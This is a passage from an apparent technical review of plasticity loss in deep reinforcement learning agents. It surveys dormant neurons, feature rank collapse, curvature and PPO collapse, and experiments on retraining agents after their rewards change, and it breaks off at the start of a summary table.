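Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in Rainbow agents with networks four times the usual width. Dormant neurons were concentrated in the fully connected layer just after the encoder, with few in the encoder. When they averaged each of the encoder's feature maps into a single number, the fully connected layer had far fewer inputs, fewer neurons became dormant, and scores rose. Rainbow has no separate critic, but it begins to turn image features into values in this layer.

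### Whether dormancy causes the loss

Some evidence suggests that dead units contribute to plasticity loss. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports significantly less plasticity loss with methods that keep units from dying. In *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), networks with less than about 8% dead units reached accuracies of 27% to 33%, while those with more than 25% dead units reached 20% or lower. The correlation between dead units and accuracy was −0.51, which leaves about three quarters of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

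The link between inactive units and plasticity is weaker in reinforcement learning. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* examined 128 DQN agents and found only a weak correlation, positive in some tasks and negative in others. Juliani and Ash, in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), found that PPO agents with more dead units earned less reward. But weight size could account for this relationship, so dead units may be a by-product of weight growth.

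Networks can also learn well with few live units. Norton's Pong agents reached expert play with only 3 to 8 of their 64 units live, although they took far longer to train than ordinary agents. In Breakout, a much lower learning rate in the layer after the encoder kept more units alive, but the agents scored lower, possibly because the lower rate itself slowed their learning. One of Nakatsuka and Kubo's image classifiers learned new tasks no worse than a fresh network, even though 91.3% of the units in its first hidden layer were dead.

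Nakatsuka and Kubo also tested cause more directly. They took the activation slopes from an early, healthy stage of a network's training and gave them to the same network after it had degraded. The swap initially changed only the gradients used for learning, not the network's weights, outputs or loss. In three settings, the healthy slopes raised accuracy on the next task by 21 to 76 points. The reverse swap lowered it by 6 to 68 points. On a series of tasks with scrambled pixels, however, healthy slopes did not help, although degraded ones still did harm.

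The swaps involved small image classifiers, but they are good evidence that blocked gradients can cause plasticity loss. Dead units block gradients, so they can cause it too. Their effect depends on whether the remaining live units are enough for the new task, and a network with few dead units may have lost plasticity in some other way. Klein and colleagues consider it unclear whether dormancy is a main driver of plasticity loss in reinforcement learning or only accompanies it. Training a copy of an agent on new targets is a better test of whether it can still learn from a corrected reward than counting its dormant neurons.

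## Feature rank collapse, weight growth and failing gradients

A network can have many active neurons and still lack useful features. If a hundred neurons all respond to the same thing, they give the output layer little more information than one neuron would. Dormancy scores don't detect this redundancy, so researchers also measure feature rank, the rank of the activations in the network's last hidden layer. Other researchers look for the cause of plasticity loss in the size of the weights or in the gradients.

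### Effective rank

To measure rank, researchers feed the network a batch of states and record its d features for each one in a matrix Φ. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, describe how strongly the features use each of d independent directions. In a trained network, few singular values are exactly zero, so counting the nonzero ones reveals little. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the effective rank, which is the smallest number of directions that make up nearly all of the total:

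$$\text{srank}_\delta(\Phi) = \min\Big\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 1 - \delta\Big\}$$

They set the tolerance δ to 1%, so the effective rank is the number of singular values, counted from the largest, needed to reach 99% of their sum. If a network's feature matrix has singular values 40, 30, 20 and 10, the first three add up to only 90 out of 100, so the rank is 4. If the values are 99.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the first is enough by itself and the rank is 1.

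A low rank makes states hard to tell apart because the network computes each value as a weighted sum of features, V(s) = w · φ(s). Suppose the maze agent's network has two features, which are (2, 4) in the west room and (1, 2) in the east room. Whatever the output weights w are, the west room is worth exactly twice as much as the east room. When the reward moves to the green lamp, no output weights can make the east room worth 1 and the west room worth 0. (Adding a constant to every value would rescue this two-room case, but not a maze with many rooms.)

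Effective rank depends only on the proportions among the singular values, so it does not change when all the features shrink by the same factor. If singular values of 40, 30, 20 and 10 each shrink a hundredfold, the effective rank is still 4. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, who studied games in which features collapse toward zero, used an unnormalized feature rank, which counts the singular values above a fixed cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, the same shrinkage lowers this count from 4 to 0. Some researchers square the singular values before summing them, which gives weak directions less influence. Values of 90, 5, 3 and 2 have an effective rank of 4 without squaring and 1 with it, so ranks from different papers may not be comparable.

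### How bootstrapping lowers rank

Kumar and colleagues found that rank fell in DQN agents on Atari games and in actor-critic agents that controlled simulated robots. The effect was most consistent in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed dataset. After an initial period of learning, the offline Atari agents used only 20 to 100 of 512 possible directions, and their scores generally fell along with their rank. Four times as much data did not prevent the decline. In agents that collected their own experience, more updates per step made the rank fall sooner.

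The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time, mostly in small grid mazes. Rank still fell when the network only had to evaluate a fixed policy, and when they gave it fresh random weights at the start of every round of fitting. It did not collapse when the network learned from the rewards that followed each state instead of from bootstrapped targets.

That last result shows that rank collapse can occur without plasticity loss. A fresh network has no damage from earlier training, so its low rank must have come from the targets, which the previous network had produced. Plasticity loss is usually measured by comparing a network with a fresh one trained on the same targets, and that comparison would show no loss here.

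A simplified model suggests how targets could do this. With a fixed policy and dataset, each round of bootstrapping smooths the previous estimates before they become new targets. In the simplest case, a pattern in the rewards with smoothing factor λ has, after k rounds, a gain of

$$1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^{k-1}$$

After one round, a pattern with λ = 0.9 and another with λ = 0.5 both have a gain of 1. After ten rounds, the gains are 6.5 and 2.0. This growing difference lowers the effective rank, but the gains level off at 10 and 2, so this mechanism alone need not reduce the features to a single direction. Kumar and colleagues also analyze a deep network without nonlinearities and conclude that rank keeps dropping as the estimates approach the correct values. Their analysis assumes a preference for low rank as a stand-in for the effect of gradient descent.

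They also tried to raise the rank directly by penalizing the gap between the largest and smallest singular values, though they concede that this treats a symptom. In offline learning, the penalty improved DQN on all 16 Atari games tested, with a median gain of 74.5%. When agents collected their own data, it raised Rainbow's median performance by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%.

### Why rank is an unreliable predictor

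In *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested whether an agent's feature rank predicts its score. Among Atari agents trained with one algorithm and a few learning rates, those with higher rank scored higher. When the researchers included more models and a wider range of settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed rank scored as well as the best in the first set, and some with high rank scored badly.

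Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the final feature rank by about 67 on average. Across 256 configurations on two Atari games, rank correlated with score in ReLU networks but not in tanh networks. Dead units probably explain the difference, and a low rank in a ReLU network is often a sign that many units are dead. Dead units add nothing to the rank, so if 400 of a layer's 512 units are dead, its rank cannot exceed 112.

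A low rank can also belong either to an agent that has barely started learning or to one that is failing, depending on when in training it occurs. In offline DQN agents with ReLU units, rank often collapsed to a single digit within the first few updates. This did no harm, since the agents were learning simple behaviors that ignored most of what was on the screen, and rank rose as they learned more complex ones. If training went on long enough, rank could collapse again, often to 1. By then many units were dead, and the score often collapsed as well.

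Gulcehre and colleagues also concluded that bootstrapping alone cannot explain rank collapse. They trained networks by behavior cloning, which imitates the actions in a dataset and uses no value targets. These networks also lost rank at high learning rates, although DQN lost rank at lower rates. At the default settings, the cloned networks kept a high rank, but DQN outscored them with a much lower rank. In another experiment, they copied a partly trained agent and continued training the copy on data from the frozen original. When the targets came from actual returns, the copy's rank rose while its performance fell.

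### Representation collapse in PPO

Most of this evidence concerns value networks, but *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) studied PPO's actor. The experiments covered six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, with both ReLU and tanh networks on the robot tasks. The actor's feature rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight combinations of robot task and activation function. Performance collapsed in three games and three robot tasks. The collapse came earlier when agents made more passes over each batch of experience.

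PPO has a safeguard that might be expected to prevent this. For every action in a batch, it compares the new probability with the old one:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

Once an update has pushed ρ above 1 + ε or below 1 − ε, that action stops contributing to the gradient. This roughly enforces a trust region, which keeps the new policy close to the old one. But updates from other states' data can still change the action probabilities in this state.

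In a network with rich features, updates for different states interfere little. Moalla and colleagues show how they interfere in a toy policy with a single live feature. Suppose this feature equals 1 in state x and 2 in state y, and the same action is good in both. The action starts with a probability of 0.5, and ε is 0.2, so its probability should not exceed 0.6 in either state. The probability in y reaches 0.6 first, and y stops contributing to the gradient. The probability in x is then only 0.55, so updates from x continue to change the weights that both states share. By the time the probability in x reaches 0.6, the probability in y has risen to 0.69.

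The Atari agents showed the same pattern. While their features were rich, rank was not clearly related to how far the probabilities moved outside the trust region. Around the collapse, when rank had dropped to single digits, the probabilities moved much further outside it. Moalla and colleagues limit their causal claim to this final stage, but the features had been deteriorating long before it.

After the collapse, every neuron in the actor's last hidden layer was dead. The output depended only on constant bias terms, so the agent chose among its actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state. On Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high at that point, so the critic did not cause the failure. The agents did not recover. Each new batch improved the training objective less than the one before, and the actor's error on new random targets rose sharply.

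This kind of plasticity loss destroys learned behavior. A maze agent with it would no longer favor the red lamp, because its actions would not depend on where it was. Further training would not teach it to seek the green lamp either, but it would have no old goal left to correct. By contrast, Sokar and colleagues' agents performed as well as before when their dormant neurons were removed.

Keeping the features stable helped. Moalla and colleagues added a penalty, Proximal Feature Optimization, on how far an update changes the preactivations in the actor's last hidden layer:

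$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PFO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \lVert \phi_{\text{new}}(s_t) - \phi_{\text{old}}(s_t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

With the penalty, performance no longer collapsed on Phoenix or on NameThisGame, another Atari game. Letting the actor and critic share all layers except the last helped in games with frequent rewards but hurt performance in Gravitar, where rewards are rare and the critic's features collapse. It also hurt performance in Phoenix when the researchers hid 90% of the rewards. Their networks were small and had no normalization or weight decay, so larger modern agents may behave differently.

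### Large weights, steep curvature and aligned gradients

In Moalla and colleagues' agents, preactivations kept growing before the rank fell. Weights also tend to grow during training, and Klein and colleagues describe several ways this could reduce plasticity. Large weights can push units into the flat parts of their activation functions. They can also make gradients larger and training less stable, and they can increase the curvature of the loss, which limits the optimizer's step size.

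A network with just two weights shows how weight size affects curvature. For an input x and a target y,

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_2 w_1 x - y)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_1^2} = w_2^2\,x^2$$

Let x be 1. If w₂ grows from 1 to 10, the curvature for w₁ grows from 1 to 100. Gradient descent on w₁ diverges when the step size exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so the limit on the step size falls from 2 to 0.02.

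A full network has a curvature for every direction in weight space. These curvatures are described by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures along its main directions. One steep direction can slow learning in all the others by limiting the step size. If it limits the step size to 0.02, each step along a direction with a curvature of 0.01 removes only 0.02% of the remaining distance, and halving that distance takes about 3,500 steps.

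*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* tested whether the curvature increases simply because training moves a network away from its carefully chosen initial weights. It compared two networks that started from the same weights and took steps of the same size. One followed the gradient on a changing task, and the other moved in random directions. The largest curvatures grew in both, but much faster in the network that followed the gradient. The gradients for different inputs started to oppose one another only in that network.

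The same work tested how such networks learn something new. In a convolutional network that had trained on a simple image task, the error of copies from later in training fell more slowly and less steadily, but did not get stuck at a high level. For a developer trying to correct an agent, this is a milder problem than a permanent barrier, because longer training might still succeed. However, a short retraining run could make an agent look less correctable than it is.

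Gradients can fail in direction as well as in size. The standard measure is the cosine similarity between the gradients g_i and g_j for two inputs:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means learning from one input also reduces the error on the other, while a value near −1 means it increases that error. If nearly all pairs have values of similar size, the network can hardly change its answer for one input without changing its answers for the rest.

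Rank collapse makes gradients line up in this way. In a value network's output layer, the gradient for a state is the error multiplied by that state's features. If two states have parallel features, such as (2, 4) and (1, 2), their gradients are parallel too. In the maze, an update to the output layer that raised the east room's value would also raise the west room's value, which the correction is supposed to lower.

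Too little overlap between gradients is also a problem, since a network that treats every state separately can only memorize. Lyle's doctoral thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), finds that deep reinforcement learning agents are prone to memorization and traces this to the lack of structure in their early targets. A healthy network therefore needs gradients that overlap for similar states but not for all states.

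### Testing for a single cause

By 2023, researchers had proposed large weights, low-rank features, low-rank weight matrices and inactive units as explanations of plasticity loss. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* tested all four on the reasoning that if a property causes plasticity loss, its correlation with plasticity loss should have the same sign in different settings.

The test used the 128 DQN agents mentioned earlier, trained on simple tasks built from image datasets. The images, rewards, optimizers and random seeds varied. Every 5,000 training steps, the researchers measured each network's plasticity by training it on ten probe tasks for 2,000 steps each.

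None of the four properties correlated consistently with plasticity loss across tasks. Agents with larger weights had lost more plasticity on tasks with color photographs, but slightly less on tasks with handwritten digits. The correlation for the rank of the weight matrices also changed sign with the type of image, and the correlations for feature rank and inactive units changed sign with the reward structure. The correlations were weak, and in many tasks there was none.

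These results rule out any of the four properties as the single explanation of plasticity loss, but each could still cause it in some cases. A property might do damage in one task, while in another its effect is masked by a stronger one. Nakatsuka and Kubo's later experiments support this reading for inactive units, since swapping degraded activation slopes into a healthy image classifier reduced its ability to learn the next task.

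### Recent theories and their assumptions

More recent work tries to derive plasticity loss from the mathematics of gradient descent. Wu and colleagues' theory from 2026, which predicts that the newest of k episodes contributes only 1/k of the gradient, led them to a remedy called Sample Weight Decay. It makes the agent replay recent experience more often. An experience i gets a weight that declines with its age, and the agent samples it with probability p_i:

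$$w_i = \max\Big(w_{\min},\, 1 - \frac{\text{age}_i}{T}\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

If T is 1,000 steps and the minimum weight is 0.1, a new experience has a weight of 1, one from 500 steps ago has 0.5, and anything older than 900 steps has 0.1. On a task in which a simulated humanoid learns to run, sampling recent experience more often in this way improved performance by 17.3% to 30.1% over uniform sampling. The gain was largest with five updates per step, the highest ratio tested. When Wu and colleagues favored old experience instead, gradients became smaller and performance got worse.

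The 1/k result ignores target drift and assumes that the network has fully minimized its earlier loss and that the replay buffer keeps everything. Many agents use a fixed-size buffer that discards the oldest experience, so the share of new data stops shrinking once the buffer is full. The experiments show that sampling recent data helps, but stronger gradients may not be the only reason. Recent data also come from situations that the current policy visits, and the same theory shows that errors in those situations affect performance.

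The other half of the theory concerns the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that compares the gradients of the network's output for every pair of inputs. If this matrix has full rank and stays stable during training, a wide enough network can fit any targets for those inputs. Random initial weights give it full rank with probability 1, but this isn't guaranteed for weights left over from an earlier round, so rank can be lost, though the argument doesn't show that it will be.

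Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, use the same matrix to explain how a network can fail within a limited training budget. In their simplified setting, the error on a new task splits into independent parts, one for each eigenvalue λ_q of the matrix. With step size η, standard gradient descent shrinks each part separately:

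$$e_q(K) = (1 - \eta\lambda_q)^K\, e_q(0)$$

After 100 steps with a step size of 0.1, the part of the error with an eigenvalue of 1 has almost vanished, while a part with an eigenvalue of 0.001 is still at 99% of its initial size. A network can therefore learn a task in time only if most of its initial error lies in parts with large eigenvalues. As eigenvalues fall toward zero, the network can learn fewer tasks in time.

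The paper calls the loss of these directions spectral collapse and looks for it in the Hessian, which is closely related to the kernel. In a network that learned a long series of image classification tasks, many directions still had usable curvature at task 50. By task 300, all but a few isolated eigenvalues were close to zero. The collapse was visible at the start of a new task, before the network failed to learn it. Existing remedies that target quite different symptoms all prevented the collapse.

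This could be the common pathway behind several kinds of damage. But the derivation covers a network with one hidden layer, in which only the first layer's weights change and each ReLU's on-off pattern stays fixed, so units cannot die during training. Prakash and colleagues also propose combining a penalty on large weights with one that keeps feature rank high, which matched or beat existing methods. Since this remedy changes weight size and rank as well as the Hessian, its success doesn't show which of these matters.

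In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026) ask why gradient descent doesn't repair a damaged network. They prove that weight space contains traps, regions that ordinary gradient descent cannot leave once it enters them. In one kind of trap, some units are frozen because their incoming weights get no gradient, as with the dead ReLU units described earlier.

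The other kind consists of cloned units. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights produce the same output and receive the same gradient, so every update changes them in the same way and they remain copies. Together they give the network no more flexibility than a single unit would. The theorem also covers units whose individual weights differ, as long as certain sums of those weights match. It holds for any task under plain gradient descent, and also under Adam if the optimizer's running averages start out identical for the clones.

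To test this, the researchers trained a small network, doubled its width by cloning its units, and continued training. The clones stayed together under ordinary training. They separated when the researchers added noise to the gradients or used dropout, which switches off random units during training. In simple networks, a single step with noise only 1% as large as the gradient was enough to start the separation. In vision transformers, a more complex design, the clones separated but did not move far apart.

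These traps don't always prevent learning. A frozen unit can recover if its inputs change. A network of cloned units can still learn anything that the smaller network could, so a maze agent in this trap might have no trouble learning to seek the green lamp. The researchers created the clones deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often training produces them. Joudaki and colleagues argue that training does push networks toward cloned units, because the feature compression that helps a network generalize on one task also makes its units more alike.

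### Causes and correlates

Controlled experiments by Kumar and colleagues show that bootstrapping lowers feature rank in the settings they tested, although high learning rates can lower it too. Parallel features can make PPO's trust region ineffective, which follows directly from how the updates work. The evidence that this causes full-sized PPO agents to collapse is good but less direct. Proximal Feature Optimization prevented the collapse in two games, but it changed the size of the preactivations and the number of dead neurons along with the rank, so these results don't isolate the effect of rank.

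Klein and colleagues describe an experiment that tested the role of curvature in Atari agents using SAM, an optimizer that seeks flatter regions of the loss. SAM greatly reduced the largest curvature, but agents earned more reward with periodic resets than with SAM, even though resets left the curvature much higher. Steep curvature may slow learning, but it cannot be the only reason these agents lose plasticity.

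The evidence linking weight growth and low rank to plasticity loss in reinforcement learning is still mostly correlational. Klein and colleagues consider it unclear whether dead neurons cause rank collapse or the other way around. Resetting dormant neurons raises the rank, which suggests that inactive neurons are at least part of the cause.

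## Retraining agents on new tasks and changed rewards

Probe tasks measure what a copy of a network can learn from data supplied by researchers. Correcting an agent is more complicated, because the task changes while the agent keeps choosing its own actions. Researchers have retrained agents in video games, grid worlds and robot control, but they have seldom changed only the reward.

### Cycling through Atari games

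In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a single Rainbow agent on five Atari games in a fixed cycle. The agent played each game ten times, for 20 million frames each time and one billion frames in total. It kept its weights and replay buffer at every switch, but the buffer held only a million frames, so data from the previous game soon dropped out.

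The agent did fairly well on its first visits to the games. On later visits to most games, it learned more slowly and reached lower scores, until it stopped improving. DQN also deteriorated, as did Rainbow with ten games or with longer visits. The decline was smaller with visits of 10 million frames. Some experiments took 50 days, so each curve averages only five runs. Abbas and colleagues present the results as evidence that agents can fail in this way, not that they always will.

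For an idealized fresh-network baseline, the researchers recorded how a freshly initialized Rainbow agent performed on its first visit to each game, then repeated that curve for every later visit. An agent reset at each switch should match this baseline on average.

The loss depended on how the tasks differed. When the agent cycled through modes of one game instead, it clearly lost plasticity in Breakout, where some modes let the player catch or steer the ball. In Freeway, it recovered faster each time it returned to a mode and beat its earlier scores. In Space Invaders, it kept performing well in all modes but one.

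During the cycling agent's tenth visit to the game Alien, its weights changed only 20% as much as during its first, even though the loss had grown. For an agent that played only Alien, the figure was 75%. Fewer than 1% of the units in the cycling agent's later layers were still active, so little gradient reached the weights.

The remedy was a different activation function, the concatenated ReLU or CReLU, which gives each unit two outputs:

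$$\text{CReLU}(x) = [\,\max(x, 0),\ \max(-x, 0)\,]$$

CReLU turns a preactivation of 3 into (3, 0) and one of −2 into (0, 2). One output is always active unless the preactivation is exactly zero, so the unit cannot go dead. With CReLU, Rainbow matched or improved on its performance from earlier visits in all five games. The extra outputs double the number of weights in most layers, but a version with half the usual number also kept its plasticity. CReLU gave no general advantage when agents learned a single game from scratch, which suggests that it helped by preserving plasticity.

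When the agents returned to a game after 80 million frames of other games, they showed no retention of what they had learned in that game, with or without CReLU. Abbas and colleagues did not test whether an agent pursued one game's objective while playing another, which would be hard to define for games with such different screens and rules.

### New levels under the same reward

PPO has no large store of old experience, so it might seem less vulnerable. Juliani and Ash tested it in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mainly in a grid world where blue jewels earn 1 point and red jewels cost 1. Training lasted ten rounds and began with 100 mazes. Between rounds, the researchers changed the mazes in one of three ways:

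- "Permute" scrambled the agent's view of the maze in a new way.
- "Window" replaced the 100 mazes with 100 new ones.
- "Expand" added 100 new mazes to the old ones.

The experiments compared an agent that kept its weights with one whose weights were all reset between rounds, using five runs of each. The agent that kept its weights fell behind in the permute and window conditions. The window result is surprising because the new mazes came from the same distribution as the old ones. In the expand condition, earlier training helped on the training mazes, but the agent did worse than the reset one on mazes it had never seen. Results on the platform game CoinRun were largely similar.

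CReLU did not transfer well to this setting. In the grid world, it worked under the window and expand conditions but failed under permute, and in CoinRun it did not fully solve the problem. Plasticity injection did worse in the grid world than no remedy. Methods that continually pull the weights toward their initial distribution were more reliable. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent keeps discovering new rooms, these methods also raised the reward of PPO agents trained with an exploration bonus.

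Juliani and Ash never changed the rule for earning reward in these experiments, so their results concern how skillfully agents pursued the same goal, not whether they kept pursuing an outdated one. An agent that did badly in round ten may still have been seeking blue jewels, but less skillfully.

### Tasks that interfere with later ones

When researchers do change the objective, the result can depend on which task came before. Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024), in *Reset & Distill*, studied this with simulated robot-arm tasks from a benchmark called Meta-World. They measured transfer as the difference between two success rates:

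$$T = R_{\text{after earlier tasks}} - R_{\text{from scratch}}$$

A negative T means that earlier training hurt performance on the new task, which is called negative transfer. For example, if a previously trained agent succeeds 30% of the time on a task where an agent trained from scratch succeeds 80% of the time, T is −0.5.

In one experiment, agents were trained on three tasks in a row, for 3 million steps each: sweeping an object into a hole, pushing an object around a wall and closing a window. The agents used either PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic method that uses a replay buffer and rewards the policy for staying random. Both algorithms could learn the pushing task from scratch but failed completely at it after training on sweeping. They then did much better at closing the window.

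That recovery is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network simply wears out. The usual signs of plasticity loss were also mixed during the failed task. The network had many dormant neurons and a low feature rank, which suggest plasticity loss, but it also had large weight changes and plenty of curvature, which do not. Ahn and colleagues conclude that plasticity loss cannot fully explain the failure. That conclusion depends partly on how plasticity loss is defined, since a network that learns pushing worse than a fresh one has lost plasticity for that task. But the loss was specific to that task, so a general measure of plasticity could have missed it.

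The researchers then ran 780 two-task experiments. Negative transfer was generally worse for PPO than for SAC, and its severity varied with the tasks and their order. On a longer sequence chosen for strong interference, average transfer was −0.50 for SAC and −0.62 for PPO. CReLU and InFeR, each combined with a method that prevents forgetting, helped little. Replacing the learning network with a fresh one for each task raised average transfer to −0.04 and +0.03, respectively. The published version, *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adds that recent methods for encouraging useful transfer do not solve the problem either.

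Another test suggests that old knowledge itself can interfere with learning. The researchers gave SAC a freshly reset network for the pushing task but let it draw on features from a second network that stored what the agent had learned earlier. SAC still struggled, while a reset network without those features learned the task. Damaged weights in the learning network can't explain this difference, because that network was freshly reset in both cases.

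Ahn and colleagues measured only success rates, and we can't tell from a success rate of zero whether the arm was still making sweeping motions. The tasks also differ in their objects and scene, not only in their reward.

### Changing only the reward

Few experiments change the reward and leave the environment alone. Most of the ones that do use one of two designs.

In *Jelly Bean World*, Platanios, Saparov and Mitchell (2020) trained a PPO agent in an endless grid world filled with items to collect or avoid. Every 100,000 steps, they swapped which items to collect and which to avoid. The agent had to relearn the task after each swap, and eventually it could not learn either version. Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, used a variant in which the rewards for red and blue items switch between −1 and +2 every 150,000 steps.

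These experiments compare agents with one another or with simple baselines, not with a fresh network that starts learning at the swap. They also score agents by reward, but in a reversal, reward gives some indication of the agent's goal. In Anand and Precup's version, an agent that takes red and blue items equally often averages 0.5 points per item, and one that keeps collecting only the color it used to prefer gets −1. A score that stays well below a random agent's would therefore suggest that the old goal persists, while a score near the random level would suggest confusion.

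An agent can fail in such a world because its settings were poorly chosen, even if its network isn't damaged. *Position* (2024), a paper on how researchers tune continually learning agents, ran DQN in this variant for 1.5 million steps. DQN did poorly over the full run when its settings were chosen using only the first fifth of that time, which covers just two of the reward periods. A developer who tuned an agent before discovering that its reward was wrong would face a similar problem.

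The other design more directly distinguishes pursuing an old goal from incompetence. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, placed two targets in one environment. The first target was initially worth 4 and the second 2, so agents learned to go to the first. The researchers then cut the first target's reward to 1 and, for the rest of training, confined the agent to a small zone around that target. To do well when started elsewhere, the agent had to work out that the second target was now better without revisiting it during this training.

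They tested several simple agents in a grid that stored their estimates in tables instead of neural networks. One agent, which learned without a model of its environment, kept heading for the first target and collected the reduced reward of 1. Two others, which planned with a learned model, wandered back and forth and mostly collected nothing. Judged by reward alone, the first agent would seem to have adapted better, even though it was still pursuing the old target and the other two had stopped.

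This is goal persistence without plasticity loss, since a table has no neurons that can go dormant. It probably isn't lock-in, because Wan and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning algorithms can adapt once they see experience from the whole environment, and both wandering agents did.

They also tested two deep learning agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, on a simulated arm with two targets, and neither adapted to the changed reward. When DreamerV2 kept its old data, its model continued to overestimate the first target's reward, even after training resumed across the whole environment. A network can make this mistake even when it fits its data perfectly. Suppose its buffer holds 900 old visits with a reward of 4 and 100 new ones with a reward of 1. The average reward is 3.7, still above the second target's 2. It falls below 2 only when there are more than twice as many new visits as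 old ones.

Clearing the buffer corrected the estimate for the first target, but the network then forgot the rewards everywhere else. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes removing old data from the buffer only for the parts of the environment that have changed. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) makes the test harder by using random rewards and also changing the environment's dynamics.

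### When an agent never meets the new reward

An agent that never finds a new reward, like the maze agent that always steps west, cannot learn from it. This failure looks just like plasticity loss to someone who sees only the agent's behavior.

Nikishin and colleagues proposed plasticity injection partly as a way to test whether an agent has stalled because it lost plasticity. Injection doesn't change the agent's behavior at first, so if its score then rises above that of an untreated copy, this suggests that lost plasticity was holding it back. This happened with the agent in Phoenix. In Assault, another agent had stalled at around 2,800 points, and injection made no difference. At that score the game enters a new phase that requires a previously irrelevant action, so the agent's problem was apparently exploration.

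The same confound affects reward changes. In *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022) changed the rewards in Jelly Bean World either gradually or abruptly. PPO recovered from gradual changes, while DQN failed completely. PPO also did better than DQN after abrupt changes. The researchers attributed DQN's failure mainly to unsystematic exploration and old data in its replay buffer. DQN became far more stable when they adjusted both using advance knowledge of when the rewards would change. Developers who correct a reward have this knowledge because they choose when to change it.

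For agents without it, Steinparz and colleagues add a bonus for surprise. The agent learns to predict its next observation and its reward, and trains on

$$r_{\text{total}} = \alpha\, r_{\text{obs}} + \beta \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{r} - r)^2 + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\, r$$

where r is the actual reward, r̂ the predicted one, and r_obs the error in predicting the observation. If the red lamp stops paying, an agent that expected 1 and received 0 gets a surprise term of 0.5. The bonus would initially draw it back to the red lamp, because that is where its prediction failed. It would not learn that the green lamp pays until it went there.

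Klein and colleagues also report that agents with replay buffers, such as DQN, are typically more sensitive to changing environments than PPO. In the robot-arm experiments, however, PPO showed more negative transfer than SAC, which also has a replay buffer. SAC's built-in incentive to act randomly may explain some of this difference, but the experiments don't isolate its effect.

### How a narrow action spread causes both problems

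Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) linked the two problems more closely in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They studied PPO agents that choose continuous actions, such as how fast to turn a joint. The network outputs an average action μ, and the agent samples its action from a bell curve centered on μ. A separate learned number, σ, sets the width of the curve and often shrinks during training. When σ is small, the agent tries little besides actions close to μ.

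A small σ also makes the network harder to train. For a single action a,

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = -\frac{(a - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log\sigma + \text{const}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial \mu} = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 \log \pi}{\partial \mu^2} = -\frac{1}{\sigma^2}$$

A typical action lies about σ away from μ, so the gradient is typically about 1/σ in size, and the curvature is 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradient becomes 10 times as large and the curvature 100 times. A learning rate that used to be safe can then be far too high. Grieco and colleagues prove related bounds for PPO's full objective, under assumptions they could only partly check. When they periodically reset σ in a simulated robot arm, the gradient and curvature changed with it at roughly the predicted rates.

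To test adaptation, they then locked the first joint of an arm that had learned to reach targets and trained it for 500 more iterations. Across 30 runs, agents with σ reset to 1 solved the altered task within 100 iterations and did much better than agents that continued as before. Encouraging agents to act more randomly also helped, but less. The reset changed only σ, so the network's weights could still learn. On a physical arm, the policy trained with a reset scored an average of 0.045, while the others scored about −0.01. This comparison used one trained policy per method, so its statistical tests cover variation between targets, not between training runs.

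A small σ could harm learning by making updates too large, by limiting exploration, or both. In a simulated walking task with changing friction, lowering the learning rate as σ shrank prevented collapse, but the agent earned about half as much reward as agents with other remedies. This suggests that smaller updates alone are not enough. In the same task, ordinary PPO did about as well as a version with a penalty on large weights when the researchers made its σ change over training as it had in that version. They conclude that σ can fully explain why several remedies work, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one benchmark.

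Grieco and colleagues did not compare the retrained arm with a fresh network, and the arm's goal of reaching the target stayed the same. Still, their result makes other studies harder to interpret, because a full reset of a PPO agent may both replace its weights and widen its action spread. A successful reset therefore does not show whether the old weights or the narrow action spread had blocked learning.

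### Inferring goals from retraining

Most of these studies were designed to measure learning, and the evidence they offer about old goals is limited:

| Study | What changed | Comparison | Evidence about the old objective |
|---|---|---|---|
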